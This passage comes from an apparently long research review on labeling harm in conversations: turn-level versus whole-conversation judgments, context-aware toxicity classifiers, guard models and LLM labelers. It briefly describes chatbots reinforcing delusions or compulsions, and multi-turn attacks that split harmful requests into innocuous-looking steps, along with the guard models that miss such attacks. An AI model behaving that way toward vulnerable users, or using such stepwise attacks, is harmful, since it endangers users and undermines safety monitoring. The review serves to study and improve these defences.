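So 39% of harmless conversations would get a harmful label. If 1% of all conversations were harmful and the classifier caught them all, only about 2.5% of the flagged conversations would be harmful. With ten turns, just under 10% of harmless conversations would be flagged. To keep false alarms to 1% of 50-turn conversations, the classifier could flag only about one in 5,000 harmless turns.

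Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a classifier that misreads one turn of a conversation about drug overdoses, for example, will probably misread others. Suppose all the false alarms came from the 5% of conversations on such subjects, and the classifier flagged 20% of the turns in them. It would still flag 1% of turns overall, but only about 5% of harmless conversations. The 39% is therefore a warning about what can happen rather than a forecast, and the real figure has to come from tests on whole conversations.

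Requiring two flagged turns instead of one would cut the 39% to about 9%, again assuming independent errors. But this would miss conversations with a single harmful turn, and one set of instructions for making a weapon is enough to do harm. A minimum count makes more sense for bullying, because one insult doesn't meet the definition. The count would have to include only messages aimed at the same person, so the turn labels would need to record targets, as the labels on the relabeled Instagram comments record roles.

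### Harm that builds up over a conversation

All these rules work from the turn labels alone, so two conversations with the same turn labels always get the same result. If someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks a chatbot whether they have locked the door, one reassuring reply is kind and harmless. Twenty such replies in an evening may worsen the compulsion, but if each is labeled harmless, none of these rules will label the conversation harmful. A chatbot can strengthen a delusion in a similar way, by sympathizing with a suspicion, then treating it as plausible, and later relying on it as fact.

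Some harm appears in later turns that a short test never reaches. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) tested three language models on 132 malicious goals, once with the whole goal in a single message and once in a conversation with a simulated user. The table gives the models' harm scores.

| Model | Single turn | Multiple turns |
|---|---|---|
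| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% |

GPT-5-mini would have had a perfect score on the single-turn test. The models wrote different replies in the two conditions, so the gap doesn't measure how the unit of judgment changes a label on the same text. The gap is also probably larger than it would be for an ordinary sample of harmful requests, because Guo and colleagues kept only goals that call for a longer exchange. All three models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

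Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored the same conversations both turn by turn and as wholes in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They had a language model play users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as having a distorted belief confirmed. They instructed it to draw out unsafe replies from nine chatbots, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. This produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns, where a turn was one user message and the chatbot's answer. One language model then scored each turn in isolation for concerning behavior, from 1 to 10, and a stronger model scored each conversation as a whole.

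The turn scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted the conversations into four patterns: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation, and recovery after a rise. (The groups overlap a good deal, with an average silhouette score of 0.32 on a scale where 1 means clearly separate clusters.)

Some of the rise could be an artifact, because the simulated user could end a conversation once the chatbot had failed badly, so many conversations stopped at a high score. The study's *Peer Review File* reports that when the team continued the shortened conversations to ten turns, the whole-conversation score rose by an average of 0.23 points. If the high scores had been due to chance, they should have dropped back. The rise therefore seems real for these conversations, but people who aren't trying to make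 a chatbot fail may see a smaller one.

Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the harm emerges across the conversation, and that filters which check single responses largely miss it. Their scores support a weaker claim, because the average score for turns judged in isolation correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation. A judge who saw only one exchange at a time could therefore recover most of the ranking. The escalation also appeared in the scores that used no earlier context, so a filter that checked every response might have caught much of it, though perhaps later than one that followed the conversation.

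However, the chatbots differed greatly in safety, so a judge could reach a fairly high correlation just by telling the safest from the most dangerous. The correlation also can't show how many conversations had low turn scores but a high overall score, and these are the important cases for choosing a unit. A peer reviewer asked how the scores would change if the judge also saw the earlier messages. The team replied that scoring every turn that way would cost too much, and called this a limitation.

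A further experiment shows that one reply can affect later ones. The team took about 500 conversations, rewrote the first seriously concerning reply in each to make it safer, and let the conversation continue from there. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower than in the original conversations. A label on the first seriously concerning reply alone leaves out this effect on later replies.

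### Clinicians' ratings of exchanges and conversations

Weilnhammer and colleagues also had 27 doctors rate 375 of the turns. For each turn, the doctors saw only the user's message and the chatbot's answer, and were warned that the exchange might refer to things they hadn't seen. Doctors who rated the same exchange agreed only modestly. Their scores correlated at 0.41, and the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical ratings on which 1 is perfect, was 0.31. The language model's scores correlated with a doctor's at 0.49.

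A psychiatrist rated 270 whole conversations, one of the three runs for each combination of user and chatbot. The intraclass correlation between the psychiatrist's ratings and the language model's was 0.73.

These figures don't show that whole conversations are easier to judge. The 0.31 measures agreement among doctors, while the 0.73 measures agreement between one psychiatrist and a language model. That psychiatrist was the paper's first author and had helped to design the scoring, whereas the doctors were mostly general practitioners or gave no specialty. The two figures also use different versions of the coefficient. If one rater scores everything two points higher than another, the version used for the doctors normally counts this as disagreement, and the version used for the psychiatrist normally doesn't. To find out whether the unit matters, several clinicians would have to rate the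 same material both as single exchanges and as whole conversations.

The low agreement on single exchanges is still a problem for using such ratings as a standard. The team picked exchanges from across the whole range of the language model's scores, which should have made it easier for doctors to agree on which were worse. Missing context may be one reason agreement was low.

### The person behind the transcript

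In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin (2026) agrees that evaluators should judge the whole dialogue rather than its last message. Evaluators should report when warning signs first appear, how they build up, and whether the chatbot's attempts to intervene are early and sustained. Morrin also wants them to check short tests against much longer ones, because harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, and ten simulated turns cover very little of that.

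But Morrin argues that even a complete transcript is not enough, because it doesn't reliably reveal a person's mental state. Two people can write much the same words while one is calm and the other is agitated. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, and some whose thoughts are hard to follow pose no danger to themselves. A chatbot can also do harm without writing anything that looks unsafe if its user stops sleeping, withdraws from other people or can't stop chatting.

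Morrin therefore proposes measuring what happens to people. After a conversation, researchers could ask participants how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and then track their sleep and behavior. Patients could also agree to donate transcripts, which researchers would link to their health records, including hospital admissions and self-harm.

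This objection applies fully to simulated conversations, which have no real user to follow up with. It matters less for labels on what a chatbot did. Helping a user plan a suicide is a serious failure even if the user never acts on the plan, and a rater can see that failure in the text. With reassurance or emotional dependence, the same replies may help one user and harm another. A harm label on such a transcript is closer to a prediction, which researchers can test only by finding out how the users fared.

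## Training and testing classifiers with and without context

The labels in most public harm datasets come from raters who read each message alone, but classifiers trained on them usually have to judge messages from conversations. To find out how much this mismatch matters, researchers could have raters label the same messages twice, once alone and once in context. They could then train four classifiers, one for each combination of training labels (out-of-context or in-context) and input (the message alone or with its context), and test all four against in-context labels on new messages.

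When two classifiers read the same input but one learned from labels made with context and the other from labels made without it, the gap between their scores measures how much labeling without context hurts performance. The benefit of reading context can be measured by training both classifiers on the same labels and showing the context to only one. The researchers would also need separate scores for messages whose labels change when context is added, because the many messages that mean the same with or without context would otherwise hide any difference.

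The table shows which of the four combinations each team tested against in-context labels.

| Study | Out-of-context labels, target alone | Out-of-context labels, target and context | In-context labels, target alone | In-context labels, target and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Menini and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Xenos and colleagues | Perspective only | Perspective only | No | No |
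| Anuchitanukul and colleagues | Commercial tools only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### No clear gain on Wikipedia comments

Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested all four combinations, although their two sets of labels covered different comments. They used BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word. The table gives ROC AUC in percent, averaged over five random splits of the data.

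| Classifier | Out-of-context labels | In-context labels |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, target alone | 56.5 | 56.4 |
| Two LSTMs, one for the target and one for the parent | 56.1 | 58.0 |
| BERT, target alone | 75.9 | 73.5 |
| BERT, target and parent as one text | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| BERT for the target, LSTM for the parent | 74.6 | 74.5 |

Neither the parent comment nor the in-context labels made a consistent difference, but the experiment was unlikely to detect a modest one. Each test split had only about 30 toxic comments, so the standard error of an AUC near 75 is about five points. Averaging over five splits reduces the noise, but only to a limited extent because all the splits draw on the same 151 toxic comments.

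The training sets were also small and unequal, with about 35 toxic comments labeled out of context and 91 labeled in context. BERT did about as well with the smaller number of toxic comments, which might mean that out-of-context labels transfer well, but the results are too noisy to tell.

Two classifiers with much more training data did better when given the parent comment. Perspective's score rose from 79.3 to 81.9, and that of a BERT model trained on 100,000 comments from Civil Comments rose from 78.1 to 81.7. Both had been trained on single comments labeled out of context, and the team joined the parent to the target comment at test time. Neither gain was statistically significant at the strict threshold of 0.01. The paper's finding of "no evidence" that context helps is accurate, but it doesn't show that context is unhelpful.

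### Labels and inputs that changed together

Classifiers detecting abusive tweets scored much lower with context than without it. Menini and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on single tweets with out-of-context labels, and others on tweets with their threads and in-context labels. They tested each classifier on the kind of labels it was trained on. Macro F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless tweets. The last column comes from a second run, in which both datasets had the same numbers of abusive and harmless tweets.

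| Labels | Input | Macro F1 | F1 on abusive tweets | Macro F1, equal class sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-context | Tweet alone | 0.893 | 0.826 | 0.903 |
| In-context | Tweet and one earlier tweet | 0.766 | 0.572 | 0.772 |
| In-context | Tweet and all earlier tweets | 0.756 | 0.554 | 0.766 |

The second run shows that the gap isn't due to abusive tweets being rarer in the in-context data. But the training labels, the input and the test labels all differ between the first row and the others, so the scores do not measure transfer. The out-of-context labels may just be easier to predict, since they follow swear words more closely.

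The label counts allow a rough estimate of transfer. Out of context, raters called 1,472 tweets abusive, and in context they called 800 abusive, with 601 tweets in both groups. Imagine a classifier that reproduced the out-of-context labels perfectly. Measured against the in-context labels, its F1 on abusive tweets would be

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 601}{1472 + 800} \approx 0.53$$

A classifier with a perfect score on one set of labels would therefore do poorly on the other. BERT scored only slightly higher, at 0.57, after training on in-context labels and with the previous tweet as input. Rater inconsistency lowers both figures, because no classifier can predict random changes in the labels.

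*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* makes the missing comparison on a lightly corrected version of the tweets. Anuchitanukul and colleagues dropped 155 tweets whose flips looked arbitrary and changed 106 in-context labels that they considered wrong. When they trained and tested BERT on in-context labels, its F1 on toxic tweets was 0.403 with the target tweet alone and 0.390 with context added using Menini and colleagues' method. The added context made little difference, so most of the drop in the earlier study probably came from the change of labels.

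### Other ways to read a thread

Anuchitanukul and colleagues suspected that joining all the messages into one or two blocks of text made the thread's structure hard to use. They built three classifiers in which BERT turns the target and its context into separate lists of numbers, which a final layer combines. The first summarizes the whole context at once, the second adds up the lists for each context message, and the third processes the messages in order with a recurrent network.

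The next table compares F1 on toxic messages. The right-hand column gives the best score among the three new classifiers for each dataset. This makes context look slightly more helpful than it is, because the highest of three scores is partly luck.

| Test data | Target alone | Best new classifier with context |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.403 | 0.413 |
| Tweets whose label had flipped | 0.194 | 0.220 |
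| Build it Break it Fix it, replies in dialogues | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset, all entries | 0.511 | 0.525 |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset, abuse that raters could recognize only in context | 0.562 | 0.681 |

Anuchitanukul and colleagues report gains of 0.14 and 0.17 on the two sets of tweets in the text of their paper, but their table shows gains of only 0.01 and 0.03. Their significance tests also don't show that the new classifiers were more accurate, because they tested whether two classifiers' scores were distributed differently, which can happen even when both are right equally often.

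The large gain in the last row is more convincing. Every message in that set is abusive, so precision is always 1 and recall can be calculated from the F1 scores. Recall rose from 39% to 52% when the classifier processed the earlier messages in order. A classifier can raise recall by flagging more messages overall, including harmless ones. Microsoft's Azure moderation tool, for example, found 43% of these abusive messages without context, but on the full dataset it flagged 24% of the harmless entries, compared with 18% for BERT with the target alone. But the recurrent classifier also had the highest F1 on the full dataset, so extra false alarms probably don't explain its gain.

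On the flipped tweets, by contrast, all the classifiers trained on real tweets did worse than one that flags every message, which would have scored about 0.28. Most of these tweets had looked abusive alone but harmless in context, and BERT, given only the target tweet, flagged 71% of the harmless ones.

Anuchitanukul and colleagues then trained a classifier only on invented examples, including harmless tweets full of profanity and toxic ones without any. Its F1 on the flipped tweets more than doubled, to 0.449, but fell to 0.237 on the whole test set. It had apparently learned to reverse the usual rule that swearing signals toxicity, rather than when the rule applies. Adding invented toxic contexts to the real training data worked better, with F1 scores of 0.425 on all the tweets and 0.264 on the flipped ones.

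### A modest gain for hate and counter-speech

Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to sort Reddit replies into hate, counter-hate and neutral, using in-context labels throughout. The table gives F1 scores. The extra training used comment pairs with lower rater agreement and a separate dataset on whether replies agree with or attack the comment before them.

| Training | Input | Hate | Counter-hate | Weighted average of all classes |
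|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Reply alone | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Basic | Reply and parent | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| With extra training | Reply alone | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| With extra training | Reply and parent | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Including the parent raised the weighted average by three points in both cases. The paper describes its context-aware models as significantly better, but it compares all of them with the model in the first row, so the significant result for the best model reflects both context and extra training. With basic training, the gain from context alone was not significant.

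A three-point gain is still plausible, and it appeared consistently across the team's training methods. The team read the errors that the parent had helped to fix and found that about half involved replies with too little information to judge alone. In one, a man mocks women with "No, they can't", which makes sense only as an answer to the question before it.

Yu and colleagues also collected out-of-context labels on every reply, but didn't train a classifier on them. Those labels matched the in-context ones for about 62% of the replies. RoBERTa, trained on in-context labels, was right about 59% of the time when it read only the reply, or 61% with the extra training. The comparison is rough because the test set contained only replies on which raters agreed fairly well. Even so, people and classifiers that read only the reply seem to be limited to similar accuracy.

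### Predicting which messages need context

Average scores can hide a benefit limited to a few messages. Xenos and colleagues measured how far Perspective's toxicity scores were from the share of in-context raters who called a comment toxic. Adding the parent comment to Perspective's input made no visible difference over all 10,000 comments. But it clearly reduced the error on comments where the share of toxic votes differed by at least 20 percentage points between raters who saw the parent comment and raters who didn't.

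Perspective may have done this without using the parent's meaning. Context lowered the toxic share far more often than it raised it, so anything that lowers Perspective's score would tend to reduce the error on these comments. A harmless parent could lower the score just by diluting the insulting words. The team tried artificial parents of different lengths and tones, but reports only that errors remained higher on context-sensitive comments. Comparing real parents with random ones would show how much of the benefit came from the content.

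Since such comments are rare, Xenos and colleagues trained a model to find them. For each comment $p$, it predicts

$$\delta(p) = s_{\text{alone}}(p) - s_{\text{context}}(p)$$

where each $s$ is the share of raters in one condition who called the comment toxic. A BERT-based version reached a ROC AUC of 80.5% at picking out comments whose score fell by more than the combined standard errors of the two shares. It read only the target. Giving it the parent as well didn't help, perhaps because some replies, such as "NO!!", obviously depend on something earlier.

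The team then ran the model on the rest of the 2 million Civil Comments and had raters label, in context, the 250 comments with the highest predictions. Of these, 39.6% were context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of 250 random comments. Someone building a dataset could find about twice as many such comments by labeling the same number. Moderators could also use the predictions to decide when to open the thread.

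The share that truly depends on context is probably lower, since the scores of small groups of raters often differ by chance. Also, a comment's score can fall only if at least one rater called it toxic, so the model may partly be finding comments that look mildly rude, on which raters tend to disagree anyway. But raters also called the parent useful more often for the selected comments than for the random ones, which suggests that the model finds some real dependence on context.

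To improve the model without more human labels, the team had it score 20,000 new comments and added the 1,000 with the highest predictions to its training data. Retraining the model on its own predictions reduced the error, but there was little further benefit after four rounds.

### When the test labels ignore context

A later study, *Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025), reports large gains from context, but they came mostly from data other than the parent tweet's text. The team trained four kinds of classifier on 153,144 replies to tweets. Adding the parent tweet's text left BERT's F1 at 0.70 and lowered the scores of the three simpler classifiers, for instance from 0.74 to 0.65 for logistic regression. BERT reached 0.82 only when the team also added counts and other data about the tweets, some of which described the reply itself, such as its length and sentiment.

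The labels came from Perspective, and the team checked them against human judgments. Since Perspective learned from raters who saw no parent comments, these are close to out-of-context labels. The parent can therefore help a classifier predict them only through correlation, for example if hostile tweets attract hostile replies. A classifier that correctly used the parent to recognize a harmless joke would be marked wrong whenever Perspective had labeled the joke abusive. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether classifiers can use conversations to judge harm.

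In *ConvAbuse* (2021), which covers abuse directed at chatbots, simpler classifiers also scored lower as the input grew from one message to two and then four. The paper suggests that the longer inputs made the data sparser, meaning that each combination of words appeared in too few examples.

### Three explanations for the missing gains

Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute their null result to the rarity of context-sensitive comments, which made up 5.2% of their small relabeled set. This explanation is less convincing for the test data, because nine of the 16 comments judged toxic in context had been judged harmless alone. Even if several of those changes were noise, a classifier that made good use of the parent comment could have performed much better.

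The tweets are stronger evidence against the rarity of flipped labels in the test data as the main cause of the small gain from context. Anuchitanukul and colleagues split their data so that 395 of the 956 test tweets had flipped labels, yet context still added only 0.01 to F1.

A better explanation is that the training data had too few relevant examples. Only 329 of the 6,316 training tweets had flipped, and the Wikipedia classifiers had at most 91 toxic in-context comments to learn from. Classifiers that were no more advanced gained far more from context on DiaSafety, which has thousands of replies that are harmful only in context. Models of that generation could therefore use context if they had enough clear examples.

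Weak models are still part of the explanation. With the same training data from the Contextual Abuse Dataset, F1 on context-dependent abuse ranged from 0.55 to 0.68, depending on how the classifier combined the messages. BERT and RoBERTa are also much smaller than current language models, so these results don't show the limits of what a classifier can do today. But a 2026 study shows that a newer classifier can also score well without using context properly.

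*Calling the Bluff* trains a classifier called BRACE on whole dialogues in Chinese, English and Spanish. BRACE estimates a dialogue's topic, marks suspicious words, judges the severity and then chooses the type of harm. With RoBERTa as its base model, it has a macro F1 of 0.934 on types of harm. The paper also tests BRACE on pairs of dialogues that end with the same message, one harmful and one benign. A classifier that used only the last message would never get both right. BRACE got both right in almost no pairs, and it often flagged the benign dialogue. Its high macro F1 must therefore come largely from cues such as topics or phrases typical of harmful dialogues.

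Of the possible explanations for these results, test labels made without context account for the least. They affect Alharthi and colleagues' results and the high score for single tweets in the study by Menini and colleagues. They can't explain the null result on Wikipedia or the small gains on the corrected tweets and the Reddit replies, because those tests used labels made in context.

### Guard models on single messages and dialogues

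Developers of guard models face the same question on a larger scale, since many of these models learn from single prompts and responses but have to check long chats. In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on dialogues that contain text and images. To create the harmful dialogues, they had one AI model try to draw dangerous content out of another, often by starting with innocent questions or splitting a harmful request into parts. The guard models had to judge the user's side and the assistant's side of each whole dialogue separately.

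They trained their own guard model, also called LLaVAShield, on 4,045 dialogues, starting from a general model with 7 billion parameters that had caught almost none of the harm. The table shows the share of harmful sides that LLaVAShield and three other models found in the test set of 330 dialogues.

| Model | Harmful user sides found | Harmful assistant sides found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 13 of 170 (8%) | 22 of 129 (17%) |
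| GPT-4o | 76 of 170 (45%) | 53 of 129 (41%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 103 of 170 (61%) | 83 of 129 (64%) |
| LLaVAShield | 156 of 170 (92%) | 113 of 129 (88%) |

Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model, did far worse than GPT-5-mini, a general model without special training for this test. Its low recall could come from the images, from differences in what counts as harmful, or from how the attacks are disguised. The result isn't clear evidence of a failure to transfer from single messages to dialogues, because Llama Guard 4 already accepts multi-turn conversations and several images, and Huang and colleagues didn't test it on the same content as separate messages.

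LLaVAShield had several advantages in this test. The same process produced its training and test dialogues, and the 756 original harmful ones came from only 348 malicious goals, so variants of one goal could appear in both sets. The team also labeled the user's side of every original harmful dialogue unsafe because it had generated that side as an attack. The original safe dialogues came from a different dataset, so a model could do well partly by recognizing a dialogue's source. Nearly all the models had 100% precision on the user side, which suggests that the safe dialogues were easy to recognize.

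Huang and colleagues also tested LLaVAShield on two non-dialogue benchmarks. On MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful questions with images, LLaVAShield detected 97.6% of the unsafe cases, compared with 48.4% for GPT-5-mini and 44.5% for Llama Guard 4. But they report only recall for this benchmark, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

The other benchmark, VLGuard, includes safe examples, and the results on it are more mixed. LLaVAShield found 98.7% of the unsafe cases, with 83.6% precision and 86.8% accuracy, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 35% of the safe examples. The same calculation gives about 2% for GPT-5-mini, which found 76.8% of the unsafe cases. Training on dialogues thus gave LLaVAShield a strong tendency to flag other inputs too, which catches more harm but would cause many false alarms on a service where most inputs are safe.

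When a classifier trained on single messages is tested on dialogues, some poor results may come from the difference in input length alone, even if it classifies each message well. The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue classifiers, for example, did much worse when the number of earlier messages differed between training and testing.

### Comparisons still missing

None of these teams ran the full four-way design on messages that raters had labeled both with and without context. Both kinds of labels already exist for the 8,018 tweets, the 10,000 Civil Comments and the 6,846 Reddit replies. Researchers could train a current language model on each set of labels, with and without context in its input, and report its scores separately for messages whose labels changed when raters saw the context. They would also need raters to label some of the messages in context a second time, to estimate how well any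 classifier could do given the raters' inconsistency.

A fair comparison of guard models would start with two copies of one base model and a single collection of dialogues. One copy would learn from separately labeled exchanges and the other from whole dialogues, with the same amount of text and the same safety policy. Testing both copies on exchanges and on dialogues would separate the effect of the unit of judgment from differences in models, data and definitions of harm. The dialogues would have to include pairs with the same final message but opposite labels, as in *Calling the Bluff*, so that a copy couldn't do well by ignoring everything before it.

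## Language models as labelers of snippets and conversations

Researchers increasingly use language models for the labeling that crowd workers used to do. Yue and Vance expect models to replace Perspective too, since Google is closing it at the end of 2026. A model can cheaply label every reply twice, alone and in context, and it won't skip the context to save time. But it may not use the context as people do. When Yue and Vance showed models the parent comment, the models flagged more replies as toxic, whereas human raters had called fewer replies toxic in context.

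### The same question for raters and models

Yue and Vance studied 1.25 million news comments in about 271,000 reply threads from Civil Comments, whose crowd raters had seen each comment on its own. They asked seven models the same question the raters had been asked, and the models could answer "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". Two were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and the rest were open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo-2, Granite and Llama). Haiku and Qwen labeled all the comments, and the other five labeled a sample of 60,668.

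Each model also labeled the replies with their parents shown. It was told to rate only the reply, so the unit of judgment stayed the same while the context changed.

Haiku flagged 22.4% of the replies when given them alone and 30.9% when also given the parent. Sonnet's share rose from 27.6% to 30.0%. Haiku's increase is too large to be random variation, because a second run on the sample, without parents, changed only 2.4% of its flags.

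People, by contrast, had called fewer of Xenos and colleagues' 9,903 replies toxic when shown the parent comment, although part of that fall may be because the two sets of human ratings came from different projects. With the parent shown, people called 1.2% of the replies toxic, while Haiku flagged 30.4%. Even if Haiku caught every reply that these raters called toxic, at least 96% of its flags were on replies they considered harmless. A researcher who used Haiku to measure the effect of context would have concluded that context makes news comments look more toxic.

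### Toxic replies to toxic comments

The reply risk ratio measures how much likelier a reply is to be toxic if its parent is toxic:

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{reply toxic} \mid \text{parent toxic})}{P(\text{reply toxic} \mid \text{parent not toxic})}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies have a toxic parent comment. If 15 of those 100 replies (15%) and 54 of the other 900 (6%) are toxic, the ratio of the two shares is 2.5. Researchers use this ratio to study whether toxicity spreads from one comment to the next.

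Yue and Vance calculated the ratio for the replies that people had labeled both alone and in context.

| Labeler | Reply alone | Reply and parent |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2.48 | 3.36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| Gemma | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Qwen | 1.70 | 0.98 |

A labeler that flags many comments will produce a lower ratio, regardless of how it uses the context. If a model found all the toxic replies in the example but also flagged 20% of the harmless ones at random, it would flag 32 of the 100 replies to toxic parent comments (32%) and about 223 of the other 900 (24.8%). The ratio would drop from 2.5 to 1.3.

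Some of the changes in the table may therefore come from Haiku flagging more replies with the parent shown, and people flagging fewer. But this can't fully explain the changes for the models. On the larger sets of comments, the ratio fell for all seven models when they saw the parent. It fell even for Gemma, whose threshold Yue and Vance had set so that it flagged about 7% of the replies with the parent, close to the share it flagged without the parent.

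The rise for human raters is less certain because they called only about 119 of the 9,903 replies toxic in context. If 7.6% of the parents were toxic, as in the whole corpus, about 26 of those toxic replies answered a toxic parent. A rough 95% interval around the in-context ratio of 3.36 would then run from 2.2 to 5.2, which includes the ratio without context.

Yue and Vance attribute part of the models' drop to a contrast effect, in which a toxic reply looks less toxic next to a toxic parent comment. Without the parent, Haiku flagged 68% of the toxic replies to toxic parents and 65% of those to civil parents. With it, Haiku flagged 69% and 73%. The gap therefore opened mainly because Haiku flagged more of the toxic replies to civil parents, while its rate for those to toxic parents barely changed. The gap was wider for Qwen, which flagged 17% of the toxic replies to toxic parents and 27%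 of those to civil parents.

Another check compared replies that had received exactly the same votes from at least 20 raters. With the parent shown, Haiku was 0.92 times as likely to flag a reply to a toxic parent as an equally rated reply to a civil one, and Qwen was 0.65 times as likely. Without the parent, the figures were 1.00 and 0.96. This supports the contrast effect. The main cause is unlikely to be that the models blamed replies for insults in the parent, because that would have made them flag replies to toxic parents more often.

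The human raters showed no sign of judging retaliation more leniently than an unprovoked insult. Such leniency isn't unreasonable, but a model that applies it will rate hostile exchanges as milder than people do.

### The bias against "you"

The models were also more likely to call a comment toxic if it addressed someone directly. Among comments that the crowd had called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word such as "you" or "your", and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, compared with the majority of the other raters, the share rose only from 6% to 10%.

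To test whether the word "you" itself made models more likely to label a comment toxic, Yue and Vance swapped "you" and "they" in comments and had the models label both versions. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among harmless replies at least two levels down in a thread, changing "you" to "they" lowered the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. Among harmless replies that contained "they" but no "you", changing "they" to "you" raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%.

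Some of the comments behind these figures are rude, even though no rater called them toxic, such as "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child." Insulting someone directly is arguably worse than making the same insult about a third person, so part of the models' response to "you" may be justified. But the bias also appeared among the comments that the toxicity detector Detoxify scored as least toxic, both on the news sites and in four sets of forum discussions. Among those comments, three or more second-person words made a false alarm from Haiku about four to 13 times as likely.

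The bias distorts comparisons between parts of a thread, because replies lower down address other people more often. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more levels down. Haiku flagged non-toxic comments with such a word 16.9 percentage points more often than those without one. The 38-point difference in second-person wording would therefore make its false alarm rate about 6.4 points higher (0.38 × 16.9) at those levels than at the top of a thread.

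Toxicity falls slightly with depth in the crowd's labels, by 0.12 points per level, but rises by 0.93 points per level in Haiku's. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" throughout the sample, Haiku's error in this trend shrank by two-thirds.

### Why the parent enlarged the error

When Haiku was given the parent of each reply, the gap between its trend and the crowd's grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, even though the parent should help a model recognize that "you" is the person being answered. On the replies that people had relabeled in context, the gap between Haiku and those raters was 2.05. Sonnet's error hardly changed. Qwen's trend had been close to the crowd's without the parent, but its error was 0.72 with it.

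When Haiku's input included the parent comment, the pronoun "you" was no longer the main cause of its error. Yue and Vance replaced "you" in both the reply and its parent, but this removed only 25% of the error among replies where at least one of the two comments addressed someone. The remaining error came from pairs in which both comments addressed someone. In those pairs, Haiku's false alarm rate rose from 36% for replies one level deep to 50% for replies five or more levels deep. After the edits, it still rose from 30% to 41%.

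Haiku therefore seems to respond to something else about two people addressing each other. It may mislabel back-and-forth arguments as hostile, and such arguments are probably more common deep in a thread. If so, showing the parent would increase the error by making the argument visible. The experiment doesn't identify which features of the exchange matter.

Both attempts to fix the error made it larger, at least when Haiku was given comments alone. Telling the model that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the error by 0.26 points per level, and letting it reason at length increased it by 0.83.

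The bias against "you" did not appear in Xu and colleagues' chatbot dialogues, where most harmless turns address the other speaker. But Haiku's labels still showed a different pattern from people's. By the human labels, a turn was 1.21 times as likely to be unsafe after an unsafe turn, but by Haiku's labels, made with the previous turn shown, it was 0.86 times as likely.

### What an agreement score leaves open

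A typical check of a model labeler compares a few hundred of its labels with human ones and reports the overall agreement. An example from Yue and Vance shows how this can miss a serious error. In the example, a thread has seven levels with the same number of comments at each, and 10% of the comments at every level are toxic. A model finds 80% of the toxic comments. It wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones at the top level and one percentage point more at each level below, up to 11%. Its kappa is 0.58, as high as the agreement between human labelers in many harm datasets. But its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level, although the true rate is constant.

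Yue and Vance also proved that, on the news comments, a labeler could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, even if it had a kappa of 0.9 and flagged as many comments as the crowd did. It would reach those extremes only if its few errors fell in the worst possible places. In practice, labelers with higher kappas usually distorted the trend less.

The seven models Yue and Vance tested did not agree closely with people. Their kappas on the news comments were between 0.10 and 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a single human rater, so an ordinary agreement check would have raised doubts about all of them. But that check would have been a poor guide to which model to use. When Yue and Vance had every model flag about as many comments as the crowd did, Sonnet had the highest kappa and also the largest error in the trend.

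The reply risk ratio is even harder to check, because it depends on the labels of a reply and its parent, and a small random sample of single comments will rarely include both.

### GPT-4 on the DICES conversations

An earlier comparison looked more favorable to models. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had GPT-4 rate the 350 DICES conversations that more than 100 people had each rated. The model analyzed each conversation before scoring it from 1 to 5. Its scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the share of people who called the conversation unsafe. When converted to yes or no, the scores still had a correlation of 0.59, higher than 81% of individual raters achieved. The newer GPT-4o reached 0.51, about the same as the median rater.

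The DICES raters judged only the chatbot's last reply. If GPT-4 scored the whole conversation, some of its disagreement with the raters came from this difference in the unit of judgment.

Other disagreements were about what counts as harm. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most people called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given innocuous answers to requests for advice. It rated 21 conversations unsafe that most people called safe. In 15 of these, the chatbot had made a biased statement that people did not see as harmful, or had answered a user's biased statement neutrally. GPT-4 must have considered the user's message to rate the neutral answers unsafe. But it was always given the conversation, so the study can't show whether context changed its ratings as it changes people's.

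### Judges that read whole dialogues

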